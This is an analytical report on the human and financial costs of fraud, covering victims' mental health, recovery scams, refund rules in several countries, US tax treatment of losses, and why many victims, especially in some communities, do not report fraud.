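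The formula also fails when a fraudster takes everything, because the calculated harm becomes infinite. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky raised a broader objection in their 1979 work on prospect theory. They argued that people judge a loss against what they are used to having, not by their total wealth. A retiree who loses $50,000 may therefore feel the loss badly even with $950,000 left.

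### Illness, shame and lost independence

None of these formulas includes the effect of the deception itself. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, reviewed 21 studies and found that victims' distress was more consistently associated with betrayal and emotional manipulation than with the size of the loss. In a survey of 4,425 people in Madrid, fraud victims had worse mental health and quality of life regardless of how much they had lost. A small American study found that fraud did psychological harm comparable to that of violent crime. But the size of the loss seems to matter at the extreme, since people with catastrophic losses had high rates of depression and anxiety.

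Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether fraud made people depressed or depressed people were easier to deceive. A Chinese survey that followed 21,803 people over time gives stronger evidence that experiencing fraud makes people trust others less.

There is less evidence on suicide. Bai and colleagues cite a South Korean population study that linked fraud to a higher risk of suicide among older people. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and referred 38 of them, about one in 100, to a specialist for suicide intervention. Most of the 3,780 had not known it was a fraud. The FBI gives no comparison group, and its agents may have missed people who hid their distress.

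Skidmore, Halkon and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Harms*, studied fraud victims in two English police areas. Nearly one in five survey respondents said the fraud had significantly affected their daily life, and another quarter reported a moderate effect, according to the Police Foundation's summary of the research, *The human cost of fraud* (2026). Badly affected victims had more reason to respond, so these shares may be too high for victims in general.

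The researchers also interviewed 16 victims. Those whose health suffered most had often been victims of romance fraud or another fraud that relied on a relationship. One woman, who lost £350,000 and the man she thought she loved, described a year of grief and physical illness. Another victim lost his home and his business. A victim of tech support fraud was ashamed mainly that he had done everything the caller told him to. This kind of shame may be common in personalized fraud, because the victim takes part in it for hours or months.

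Fraud also damages families. Bai and colleagues cite British interviews in which victims and relatives described strained relationships, and other studies in which victims became suspicious of people close to them. A victim who has lost savings may need help from the same relatives who warned against the supposed lover or investment.

Some victims lose control of their own affairs. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, 17 of the 20 professionals interviewed reported clients who had lost all their savings, inheritance or compensation payouts. Some clients could no longer afford rent or a car. One professional recommended that a client no longer manage his own disability pension, even though the criminal had never taken money from it.

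Others withdraw by choice. The review *Psychological Distress and Interventions for Older Victims of Crime* found that older fraud victims had lost confidence and avoided online banking. Bai and colleagues also report social withdrawal. Staying offline or ignoring unfamiliar callers reduces exposure to fraud, but it can mean missing a call from a doctor or losing touch with friends. Complaint data don't include any of these harms.

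### Victims defrauded again

In the British government study *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime*, about one in ten people who had reported a crime to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, said they had since experienced another fraud or cyber crime.

Some criminals defraud victims again by promising to get their stolen money back, usually for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints of these recovery scams in 2025, with reported losses of $1.4 billion. The criminals posed as government officials, law firms and the FBI's own complaint center.

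The $1.4 billion probably overstates what the recovery scammers took, because the FBI notes that it may include money lost in the earlier fraud. Much of the total probably was lost that way. People over 60 reported losing an average of about $214,000 per recovery scam, close to the $202,000 they reported per cryptocurrency investment fraud, and people who had just lost their savings were unlikely to lose that much again. Adding the $1.4 billion to the losses from other frauds would therefore count some money twice.

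Cheap AI conversation is particularly well suited to recovery scams, in which criminals promise to get back money lost to an earlier fraud. A criminal who buys a list of past victims knows that they have paid once, and can build a story around what happened to them. The break-even formula implies that many victims with little money left would be worth another attempt if an AI held the conversations. The FBI's complaint data can't show whether this is happening, because its figures on recovery scams don't separate those that used AI. Some victims also never report the second fraud. One man in the English study reported an investment fraud, but not the callers who then took thousands more by promising to recover his money.

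Criminals also use victims to launder money. In March 2025 a Missouri pensioner who was buying a property sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI learned that the account's owner was the victim of an overpayment scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

### Who has to refund the money?

In most countries, the victim's right to a refund depends on who made the payment. If a thief breaks into an account and transfers money, the payment is unauthorized, and the bank usually has to refund it. If a criminal persuades the customer to make the transfer, the customer has authorized it, and protection is much weaker. Personalized fraud mostly works by persuasion, so its victims tend to get the weaker protection.

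The table shows what would happen if a victim made a domestic bank transfer to a criminal posing as a grandson.

| Place | Who bears the loss | What the main protections cover |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The two banks, half each, less an excess of up to £100 | Most domestic transfers that criminals trick people into making |
| US | Usually the victim | Electronic transfers that the victim did not make |
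| EU | Usually the victim | Unauthorized payments, with a planned extension to criminals posing as the victim's bank |
| Australia | The victim, unless a business breached its anti-scam duties | Losses linked to such a breach |
| Singapore | Usually the victim | Phishing, if a bank or phone company failed in its duties |

#### The United States

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it, a customer who reports a thief's transfer within two business days loses at most $50. Customers who are tricked into making the transfer themselves have no such right. If a criminal posing as the bank gets a customer to read out a passcode and then moves the money, the bank generally has to refund it. If the criminal instead persuades the customer to send the money to a "safe" account, the bank usually doesn't have to. Cash and gift cards have no comparable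 protection.

Some victims still recover their money. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) found a recovery rate 22 percentage points lower among victims who reported elsewhere. Reporting to a bank may not explain the difference, since people who paid by card, for example, may be both more likely to call their bank and easier to refund.

The FBI can sometimes have stolen money frozen if it learns of the theft quickly. In 2025 it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion it tried to stop, or 58 percent. But most of these cases have historically involved business email compromise. Only 642 of the 3,900 cases in 2025 involved victims over 60, and the $32.9 million frozen for them was about 0.4 percent of the losses their age group reported to the FBI.

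#### The United Kingdom

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Previously, many firms followed a voluntary code.

Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and they may deduct up to £100. They can refuse customers who fell below a set standard of caution or who report the fraud more than 13 months afterwards. But they can't apply the caution test or the deduction to customers they consider vulnerable. The rules don't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

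The £100 deduction matters most for small losses, which can do a lot of harm to people with little money. Someone who loses £150 may get back only £50, while someone who loses £10,000 gets back at least 99 percent. More than 99 percent of refundable claims are below the cap, but a victim who lost £350,000 in a romance fraud might get back less than a quarter. Many romance-baiting victims get nothing under the rules, because they buy cryptocurrency and send it to a fake trading site.

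The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms repaid 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying frauds, or £316 million, between October 2024 and March 2026. They refused 3 percent of claims because the customer had taken too little care. Of the 438,300 claims, 301,500 were in scope, so the 88 percent excludes losses from almost a third of claims.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the regulator, found that the share of losses repaid rose from 54 to 65 percent on a broader measure that includes losses outside the rules. The share ranged from 21 to 94 percent between firms, partly because they recorded data differently. Firms also judged claims differently, so two customers whom the same criminal deceived in the same way could get different refunds. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected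 none, and the share of claimants classed as vulnerable ranged from 2 to 38 percent.

Frontier Economics also found that the value of these frauds was about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, lower in the first year than in 2023. The fall was largest at the firms that had the most fraud beforehand, which Frontier Economics treats as evidence that the rules worked. This is reasonable, since those firms had the most to gain from better checks, but firms with unusually high fraud in one year would often have less the next year even without the rules.

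Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The evaluation's main figures already include many of the cryptocurrency losses, so subtracting the whole increase from the £73 million fall would be wrong. If the rules caused all of the increase in losses on payments abroad, that increase alone would offset about half of the fall.

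More recent figures are worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports, using data from the banks' trade association, UK Finance, that losses on authorized payments rose 22 percent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. Coincidentally, the regulator says firms repaid the same amount over 18 months. UK Finance counts a fraud when a bank closes the claim, so some of the increase may come from investment frauds that began before the rules, though this explanation gets weaker as time passes.

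Refunds shift the cost to banks, but banks can pass it on to customers through higher fees. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and handling claims, and says most have absorbed the cost so far. Social media companies don't help pay for the refunds, although Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud* (2026) reports that two-thirds of these frauds begin on technology platforms.

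#### The EU, Australia and Singapore

EU law requires banks to refund unauthorized payments, but customers tricked into authorizing a payment usually bear the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a regulation that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, provided the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank. Platforms that leave fraudulent content online after a warning would have to compensate the banks. The new refund right would not cover customers deceived by someone posing as a romantic partner or relative.

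Banks face growing pressure over fraud. More than 10 percent of people in Ireland said they were victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9 percent in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, covers more kinds of business than the British rules. It requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can seek compensation from a business that breached its duties. Platforms are therefore potentially liable, unlike in Britain, though victims may struggle to find out what a company did or failed to do. The duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it, so there is less evidence about the framework's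 effects than about those of the British rules.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing in which a criminal obtains the victim's login details and makes the payment. The bank bears the loss if it failed in its duties, such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties, a phone company that failed to block fraudulent texts pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it does not cover most romance and investment fraud.

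### Tax on stolen savings

Americans who withdraw money from a traditional retirement account and lose it to fraud can also owe tax on it, because the withdrawal normally still counts as income. A person who withdraws and loses $200,000 would owe $48,000 at an assumed tax rate of 24 percent. People under 59½ usually owe another 10 percent, or $20,000 in this case. A large withdrawal can also raise an older person's Medicare premiums two years later.

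Whether victims can deduct the loss from their taxes depends on why they sent the money. Since 2018, US law has barred deductions for most personal theft losses outside declared disasters, and Congress made the restriction permanent in 2025. Losses on transactions that people entered for profit are still deductible. In a March 2025 memorandum, Internal Revenue Service lawyers concluded that victims of a fake investment could qualify, as could those who moved their savings because a criminal claimed the money was at risk. Victims of an ordinary romance fraud could not, and neither could a grandparent who paid a ransom after hearing a cloned voice.

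Two victims courted in the same way can therefore owe very different amounts of tax. One who sent $200,000 to a fake trading site may be able to deduct the loss, but one who sent it for a fiancé's hospital bills can't. Del Mastro, likewise, could not deduct the $5,400 she sent to free her daughter. Those who qualify must itemize their deductions and may have to wait until they have no reasonable prospect of recovering the money.

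### People whom the figures leave out

Complaint data count the person who reports a fraud, but other people may bear part of the cost. The FBI stopped one victim from taking out a loan to send $400,000 to a scammer and another from selling her house to invest $500,000. Those losses would also have fallen on anyone who shared the house or later helped repay the loan. When a daughter pays off her father's loan, any complaint he files will show only his loss. Adding her payment as a separate loss would count the same money twice, so a better record would show how the household shared the loss.

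A criminal who clones a voice uses one person to deceive another. If the voice in Del Mastro's call was a clone, the criminals copied her daughter's voice, though the daughter lost no money. Criminals also copy celebrities and executives to promote fake investments. In August 2025, a Berlin court ruled that copying a person's voice with AI without permission violates that person's rights, according to PPC Land. Such a ruling can help against an identifiable business, but it does little against an anonymous criminal abroad.

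Stricter checks can also harm customers who are not being defrauded. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a bank's checks stop 90 percent of those and 1 percent of genuine payments. For every million payments, the bank would stop 90 frauds and nearly 10,000 genuine payments. Frontier Economics found that British firms' checks mostly slowed payments the firms considered risky, including payments abroad and payments by potentially vulnerable customers. It found little evidence of wider harm, and the number of instant payments kept growing. But that number would hardly change if banks wrongly delayed several thousand people's rent or remittances.

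A Singapore law in force since July 2025 lets police order banks to restrict a person's transactions when the police believe that person is about to send money to a scammer. This could protect the savings of someone who refuses to believe a warning, but it also takes control of the money away from its owner.

The people trafficked into scam compounds suffer some of the worst harm, but fraud statistics don't include them because they have no loss to a fraudster to report. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. These figures are uncertain because the compounds are closed to outsiders.

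AI could either reduce or increase the number of people gangs force to run scams. As it becomes cheaper than forced labor, gangs may need fewer captives. But if AI lets each captive keep up many more conversations, each one also becomes more profitable, and gangs may have reason to hold more.

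## Why do most victims not report, and which victims report least?

Complaint data include only frauds that somebody reports. To report one, a victim has to realize that it was fraud, admit it, know where to report it and think a report is worth the effort. Some victims drop out at each step, so the share who report is the product of the shares who continue at each step. The table shows how many of 1,000 victims would remain after each step, using invented shares.

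| Step | Share who get past it | Victims left |
|---|---|---|
| Realize it was fraud | 80% | 800 |
| Admit it | 75% | 600 |
| Know where to report | 50% | 300 |
| Think it worthwhile and file a report | 16% | 48 |

Most victims get past the first two steps, yet only 48 of the 1,000 appear in the data. Removing one obstacle would still leave most victims out. If every victim knew where to report, for example, the number of reports would double to 96. The steps don't always happen in this order, since some people discover the fraud only when they call their bank.

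### How many victims report?

The 4.8 percent total in the example is a measured rate from Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021), which used surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45 percent of instances, but to a government body or a Better Business Bureau in only 4.8 percent. Most of the other complaints probably went to the seller or the victim's bank.

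In the 2017 survey the median loss was $100, and three-quarters of the victims who gave a figure lost $250 or less. The 4.8 percent reporting rate may therefore be too low for people who lose their savings.

A separate national survey by the US Justice Department, also in 2017, covered fewer types of fraud, and more severe ones. Even for these frauds, only about 14 percent of victims told the police, according to Police and Security News' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021). About 40 percent told a company's customer service department, and 77 percent told family or friends.

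### Comparing complaints with customer lists

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) identifies victims from companies' own records, which avoids relying on what victims will tell a survey interviewer. Raval, an FTC economist, studied nine law-enforcement cases for which the agency had the company's customer database. For each case, Raval counted the affected customers, whom the paper calls victims, and the complaints about the company in Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's shared database. Dividing complaints by victims gave a reporting rate. To see who complains, Raval also counted victims and complaints in each of 28,604 zip codes and compared the counts with census data on residents.

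The FTC quotes two average reporting rates from this study, 2.0 percent across cases where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7 percent across cases where it was higher. Pooling all the victims in each group gives much lower rates.

| Average loss in the case | Cases | Victims | Complaints | Average of the cases' rates | Rate for all victims pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 6 | 15.4 million | 8,185 | 2.0% | 0.05% |
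| Over $1,000 | 3 | 19,858 | 774 | 6.7% | 3.9% |

The 2.0 percent is an unweighted average, so a case with 2,641 victims counts as much as one with 12.3 million. The smaller case involved PHLG, a company that passed victims' money to call centers in India, where some callers posed as the US tax authority. It drew complaints equal to 10.9 percent of its victim count, while the other five cases in the group average 0.26 percent.

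PHLG is the only impersonation fraud among the nine cases, and none is a romance fraud. About 90 percent of the PHLG complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram, which carried the money. Without those complaints, the complaint rate would be about 1 percent. Victims who paid another way might not have had a payment firm through which their complaints could enter the data.

Raval also chose only companies with at least 150 complaints, which leaves out frauds that almost nobody reported, so the reporting rates may be too high for fraud in general. The FTC describes the study as checking whether each named customer had complained, but the paper compares totals, so someone who complained without being on the customer list would still count.

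### Realizing that it was fraud

In 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up warned 3,780 people about cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent of them did not know that criminals were defrauding them. People who believe that their trading account is growing see nothing to report. The share who don't know is probably lower among all victims of this fraud, because the FBI contacted some people while the criminals were still deceiving them, and many other victims find out when they try to withdraw their money.

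How soon a victim finds out depends on the type of fraud. Del Mastro knew she had been deceived as soon as she reached her daughter. In romance fraud, the criminal explains away every cancelled meeting, and a victim may go on believing for months. People can also recognize a fraud without realizing that AI was involved.

Even a direct warning may fail. When the FTC calls older adults who seem to be losing money to someone posing as the FTC, its staff find it hard to convince them that this caller is genuine and the earlier one was not. They don't know the real official, while the criminal has had hours or days to win their trust.

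Victims may not report a small theft because they never notice it. Ideal Financial Solutions bought details from applications for payday loans, which are small, short-term loans, and took about $30 to $40 from each applicant's bank account without consent. Raval points out that some of its 2 million victims may never have looked at their bank statements. This was not personalized fraud, since nobody had to persuade the victims of anything, but a small payment to a fake seller could be just as easy to overlook or to dismiss as a bad purchase.

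### Admitting it

In the 2017 national survey, nearly a quarter of victims had not told even family or friends. Personalized fraud may be especially hard to admit because the victim took part in it, as the interviews with English victims suggested. A victim of romance fraud also has to reveal an intimate relationship and explain that the other person did not exist.

Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) quotes the FTC's study on a "general reluctance and embarrassment to report fraud". That description came from participants in FTC workshops and conferences, so it doesn't measure how many victims don't report because they are embarrassed. Interviews with victims don't measure this reliably either, because the most ashamed victims are the least likely to agree to an interview.

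Fear of blame can also deter victims from reporting, and the refund rules give them grounds for it. British victims have to describe their own mistakes to a bank that can refuse the claim for lack of care, and Americans who admit to making the payment usually have no right to a refund. Older people may also fear that relatives who learn of the loss will take over their bank accounts, and the research on brain injury described earlier suggests that this fear is reasonable.

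### Surveys miss victims too

Many victims don't mention the fraud even in anonymous surveys, where admission should be easier. In one survey of people whom US postal inspectors already knew to be fraud victims, 36 percent reported no victimization. AARP ran a similar test in 2003 and also found that many known victims did not acknowledge the fraud. Some may have been ashamed, while others may have forgotten, never realized it was fraud, or thought the questions described something else.

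Concealing fraud from interviewers affects estimates of the reporting rate as well as the number of victims. Anderson's 4.8 percent reporting rate covers only people who told an interviewer about a fraud. If 36 percent of all victims concealed the fraud from the interviewer and none of them complained to an authority, the true reporting rate would be 64 percent of 4.8 percent, or about 3.1 percent.

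The 36 percent may not apply to other frauds, because postal inspectors mostly investigate crimes that use the mail. Someone who has mailed small payments to a fake lottery for years may see them as a hobby. The victim of a fake kidnapping call is much less likely to forget it or mistake it for something else.

### Knowing where to report

A victim in the United States has to choose among many federal agencies, state authorities and the local police. Many victims instead turn to a company they already deal with. Gallup found that banks hear of far more scams than federal agencies do, but those reports usually don't reach the national systems.

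Impersonation fraud makes the decision to report harder. FTC data show that the agency is among the five government bodies fraudsters most often impersonate, and recovery scammers have posed as the FBI's complaint center. Someone who has just lost money to a fake official has good reason to distrust a reporting website that asks for details of the loss.

The FTC has tried to make reporting easier by giving legal aid organizations their own link to report fraud for their clients. This may help people who would never look for a federal website but already see a lawyer about debt or housing.

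But not knowing where to report can't be the main reason victims of large losses don't report. In three of Raval's cases, victims lost thousands of dollars on average to false business opportunities or coaching. They had a strong reason to spend an hour finding the right agency, yet there was only about one complaint for every 26 victims.

### Expecting some use in it

Reporting fraud is often a poor way to get money back. In fiscal year 2025, the FTC returned more than $311 million to consumers. In calendar year 2025, people reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses, about 50 times as much. The FTC uses reports mainly to find patterns and build cases, and the refunds usually come from companies it can identify and sue. In 2025, for example, Walmart agreed to pay $10 million to settle claims that it had let scammers use its money-transfer service. A person who sent cryptocurrency to an anonymous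 criminal abroad may never benefit from such a case.

A 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds in federal court, and the agency is asking Congress to restore it, as Rijo reports.

A fast report to a bank is more useful, because the bank may still be able to stop the payment. But a victim who takes weeks to recognize the fraud, and more weeks to admit it, will usually miss that chance. By then the victim may be right that a report won't bring the money back. It could still help investigators link the case to others, but that mostly benefits other people.

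Victims are also less likely to report small losses. They have little reason to spend an hour reporting a $35 delivery fee. In the five low-loss cases other than PHLG, where people lost about $30 to $110 on average, no case drew more than 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. The three high-loss cases drew between 28 and 144. If AI makes small personalized frauds profitable, most of the new victims will therefore have small losses and be among the least likely to report.

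Payment method may also affect whether people expect a report to help. The FTC's 2021 staff report *Serving Communities of Color* found that credit cards, which carry strong legal protection against fraud, were the most common payment method in reports from majority white areas, at almost 28 percent. Debit cards were the most common in majority Black and majority Hispanic areas, at about 27 and 24 percent, and people there also more often named cash, cryptocurrency and money orders. People who pay by methods with little protection have less to gain from reporting, so many of them are probably missing from these figures.

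### Why can an area file more complaints but report less?

Raval found far fewer complaints per victim in heavily Black areas, although complaint data seem to show that people there report readily. In 2015, areas where almost all residents were Black filed 30 to 40 percent more complaints per person than areas with no Black residents. In 2020, areas that were at least 75 percent Black again filed complaints at a higher rate than predominantly white or Hispanic areas.

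Both findings can be true, because complaints per resident depend on the share of residents who are victims as well as the share of victims who complain. The table compares two areas with equal populations. The numbers for the first area are invented, and those for the second apply Raval's estimates to them.

| | No Black residents | Only Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
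| Victims | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Share of victims who complain | 10% | 3.9% |
| Complaints | 100 | 137 |

The second area has 250 percent more victims than the first but only 37 percent more complaints, so an agency that ranked areas by complaints would think the two were fairly similar.

The 3.9 percent in the table is 61 percent lower than the 10 percent. Raval estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61 percent as the share of Black residents rises from 0 to 100 percent, and by 43 percent as the share of Hispanic residents does. The estimates control for income, education, age, household size and other area characteristics. They come from the version that the FTC cites as the published article. Consumer Action quotes smaller gaps from a 2018 version, in which complaints per victim were 44 percent lower in heavily Black areas and 36 percent lower in heavily Hispanic areas than in others.

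The Ideal case shows the same pattern and doesn't rely on a model of all fraud. People in heavily Black areas were more than four times as likely as people in mostly white or Hispanic areas to have money taken from their accounts, according to research for the FTC's 2016 report to Congress. Yet they filed about 45 percent fewer complaints about the company per victim than people in heavily white areas.

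The mix of complaints also explains part of the contradiction. Sentinel holds reports of fraud as well as complaints about lenders, car dealers and credit bureaus (the companies that compile credit records). In 2020, credit bureaus accounted for about 21 percent of reports from majority Black areas and 5 percent of those from majority white areas. Impersonation scams accounted for 12.5 percent of reports from majority Black areas and 18 percent of those from majority white areas. Majority Black areas would have needed to file 44 percent more reports per person overall to match majority white areas on impersonation scams. Their high rate of complaints therefore doesn't show that residents readily report this kind of fraud.

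### How large are the community gaps?

Raval's estimate that heavily Black areas have 3.5 times as many victims is probably too high for fraud in general. It applies reporting rates from nine cases to every fraud complaint in 2015, and two of those cases involved people who had applied for payday loans. Surveys find much smaller differences, though they compare people and Raval compared areas, so the results need not match. In the FTC's 2017 survey, an estimated 19.2 percent of Black adults, 17.3 percent of Hispanic adults and 14.9 percent of non-Hispanic white adults were victims, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Justice Department's survey that year found that 1.67 percent of Black people and 1.19 percent of white people had been victims.

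The evidence on Hispanic victims is less consistent. In 2015, areas where nearly everyone is Hispanic filed about half as many complaints per person as areas with no Hispanic residents. After allowing for lower reporting, Raval estimated that the nearly all-Hispanic areas had about 10 percent more victims. But *Who is Victimized by Fraud?*, another paper by Raval, found fewer victims per person in heavily Hispanic areas across 23 cases. Hispanic victims fairly clearly report less often, but it is unclear whether Hispanic people are victims more often.

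It is also uncertain whether the gap applies to personalized fraud. In eight of Raval's nine cases, complaints per victim in majority Black areas were 13 to 67 percent below the national average. In the ninth, the impersonation case PHLG, they were above it. After adjusting for income and other characteristics, the PHLG estimate was 18 percent lower, a difference that chance could explain. PHLG may have differed because victims found it easier to complain to the firm that had sent their money. One case with 289 complaints is not enough to tell whether impersonation fraud in general follows the same pattern.

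Raval also had the addresses of victims and complainants but not their race. The gap between Black and white victims would be larger than the gap between areas if white residents filed most of the complaints from mostly Black areas, and smaller if Black residents filed most of them.

### Testing the explanations

Raval tested several reasons why victims in these areas might report less. The table shows how much complaints per victim fall as an area's Black or Hispanic share rises from 0 to 100 percent, for different groups of cases and complaints.

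| Cases or complaints included | Fall with Black share | Fall with Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with average losses of about $30 to $110 | 52% | 76% |
| Cases with average losses above $2,000 | 80% | 47% |
| Complaints to government bodies only | 82% | 58% |
| Complaints to Better Business Bureaus only | 51% | 71% |

If people in Black and Hispanic areas reported less because they didn't notice the fraud or know where to complain, the reporting gap should shrink when losses are large. In high-loss cases, the gap was wider for Black areas, and it narrowed but did not disappear for Hispanic areas. This is fairly good evidence that lack of information is not the main cause of the gap.

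The evidence on whether distrust of government reduces reporting is mixed. The gap for Black areas is much larger in complaints to government bodies than in complaints to the nonprofit bureaus, which is consistent with distrust. But Raval argues that the mix of cases distorts this comparison. In the Ideal case, which had many complaints of both kinds, the gaps were similar, at 70 and 63 percent. In a long-running national survey, similar shares of Black and white respondents (26 and 24 percent) agreed that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country.

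Raval favors a broader explanation, that people who feel excluded from society don't expect a complaint to help them or their community. In the same survey, 39 percent of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16 percent of Black and 17 percent of Hispanic respondents. Raval also suggests that people who expect others to exploit them may see fraud as normal, or blame themselves for being too trusting. This explanation fits the data, but Raval arrived at it mainly by ruling out others, and didn't ask any victims why they had not complained.

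Poverty doesn't explain the lower complaint rate in Black areas, because the gap is about as large where incomes are high. As the Black share of residents rises, complaints per victim fall by 61 percent at a median household income of $30,000 and by 66 percent at $100,000. Asking victims directly about trust and then checking whether they had complained would test Raval's explanation better than further comparisons between areas.

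### Does language keep people from reporting?

Raval found that the reporting gap was largest in Hispanic areas with few immigrants. Where 10 percent of residents were born abroad, complaints per victim fell by 57 percent as the Hispanic share rose from 0 to 100 percent, but where half were born abroad, they rose by 52 percent. The FTC accepts reports in Spanish by telephone and online, but victims may not know this, and some immigrants may fear that giving their details to one agency will bring them to the attention of the immigration authorities. Either problem should instead make the gap largest in Hispanic areas with many immigrants.

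This result is weak evidence against a language barrier. Areas with many Hispanic residents also tend to have many people who speak a language other than English (the correlation is 0.88), so the two effects are hard to separate. The companies probably also sold mainly in English, and if so their customer lists would include few people who speak no English, whom a language barrier would affect most. The cases also predate 2019, so they can't show whether fear of the immigration authorities reduces reporting now.

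Most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish at home, and its complaint rate is lower than that of any US state. A language barrier could explain this, but so could lower exposure to fraud, fewer people online, or victims complaining to the island's own consumer agency instead. A victim survey in Puerto Rico could show which is right. If residents were victims about as often as people on the mainland but complained less, the low rate would reflect differences in reporting rather than less fraud.

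Agencies could use automatic translation to offer complaint forms in many more languages at little cost. Until they do, criminals who use AI to work in less widely spoken languages may reach victims who cannot understand the complaint form.

### What an easier website changed

The FTC says it replaced its complaint website with a simpler one on 22 October 2020 and retired the old site the same day. Grosz and Raval (2025) compared complaints just before and just after the switch to measure how much the difficult form had discouraged people from reporting. Fraud was unlikely to jump on that exact date, so they could attribute a sudden rise in complaints to the new website.

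After the redesign, complaints to the FTC rose by 28 percent, mainly because more of the people who started a complaint finished it. The new complaints were shorter and easier to read, which may mean that the redesign drew in people with less education or less experience writing to officials.

The redesign did not close the gap between white and non-white consumers. Complaints rose by similar amounts across demographic groups, and if anything slightly less among Black and Hispanic consumers than among white and Asian ones. This supports Raval's view that the difficulty of complaining doesn't cause the gap. However, the redesign could help only people who had already reached the site, not those who had never heard of the FTC or saw no point in contacting it.

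A 28 percent rise in complaints is large for a change to a web page, but it barely reduces the share of fraud that goes unreported. If 4.8 percent of victims had complained before, all of them through the site, the reporting rate would have risen to about 6.1 percent. The rise also complicates comparisons between years, because complaints increased in late 2020 even if fraud did not.

### Older victims and the relatives who report for them

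Older adults file many reports of frauds that cost them nothing, yet Parti found that victims aged 55 and over were less likely to report than younger ones. Pride could explain both findings, because people who report a loss have to admit they were fooled, while people who report a call they saw through do not.

When older victims do not report, a relative sometimes reports for them. The table shows how often someone other than the victim submitted the report in 2024 and the median loss in those reports. It covers only reports made directly to the FTC.

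| Victim's age | Share of reports that someone else filed | Median loss in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 2.4% | $549 |
| 40–49 | 2.3% | $1,000 |
| 60–69 | 3.7% | $2,500 |
| 70–79 | 5.7% | $5,000 |
| 80 and over | 15.8% | $6,000 |

The losses in these reports may be large because relatives step in mainly when a loss is big enough to notice. It is also possible that victims who need help with a report lose more because they have trouble recognizing or stopping a fraud.

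A relative also has to be close enough to notice the fraud and willing to report it, and the 53 exploitation cases described earlier suggest that victims of strangers are less likely to have such a relative. A person with mild dementia who lives alone may never realize that a friendly caller was a criminal. If nobody else sees the bank statements, that victim will probably appear in neither the complaint data nor a survey.

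## How large are the losses that nobody reports?

Because so few victims report their losses, a national total has to include an estimate of the unreported ones. The usual method is to divide reported losses by an assumed reporting rate. If people report 5 percent of the money they lose, the true total is 20 times the reported one.

People reported losing about $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024. The FTC published two estimates of the true loss that year, $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion.

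### Where the FTC's two totals come from

The higher estimate uses two average reporting rates from Raval's comparison of complaints with companies' customer lists. The FTC assumes that its database contains 2.0 percent of the money people lose in frauds of under $1,000 and 6.7 percent of the money they lose in larger ones. In 2024 the database contained $154 million in smaller losses and $12.6 billion in larger ones. Dividing each amount by its reporting rate gives $7.7 billion and about $188 billion, for a total of about $196 billion.

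The lower estimate uses the same rates for losses up to $10,000, but assumes that everyone who lost more than that filed a report.

| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (6.7%) |
| $10,000 and over | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (100%) |
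| Total | $12.8 billion | $196 billion | $31.3 billion |

The first two rows are the same in both estimates, so the whole gap of about $165 billion comes from the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more. Nobody has measured that rate, and none of the nine cases in Raval's study had an average loss that large. Yet in 2024, losses that large made up 93 percent of the money reported and came from only 13 percent of the people who reported a loss. Investment scams, which include most romance-baiting, averaged over $10,000 per victim in 2025, according to the FTC.

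If r is the share of these large losses, by dollar value, that people report, the total in billions of dollars is 19.5 + 11.8/r. The total is about $138 billion at a reporting rate of 10 percent, $67 billion at 25 percent, and $43 billion at 50 percent. Uncertainty about the rate matters most when the rate is low. Raising it from 6.7 to 10 percent lowers the total by $58 billion, while raising it from 50 to 100 percent lowers the total by only $12 billion.

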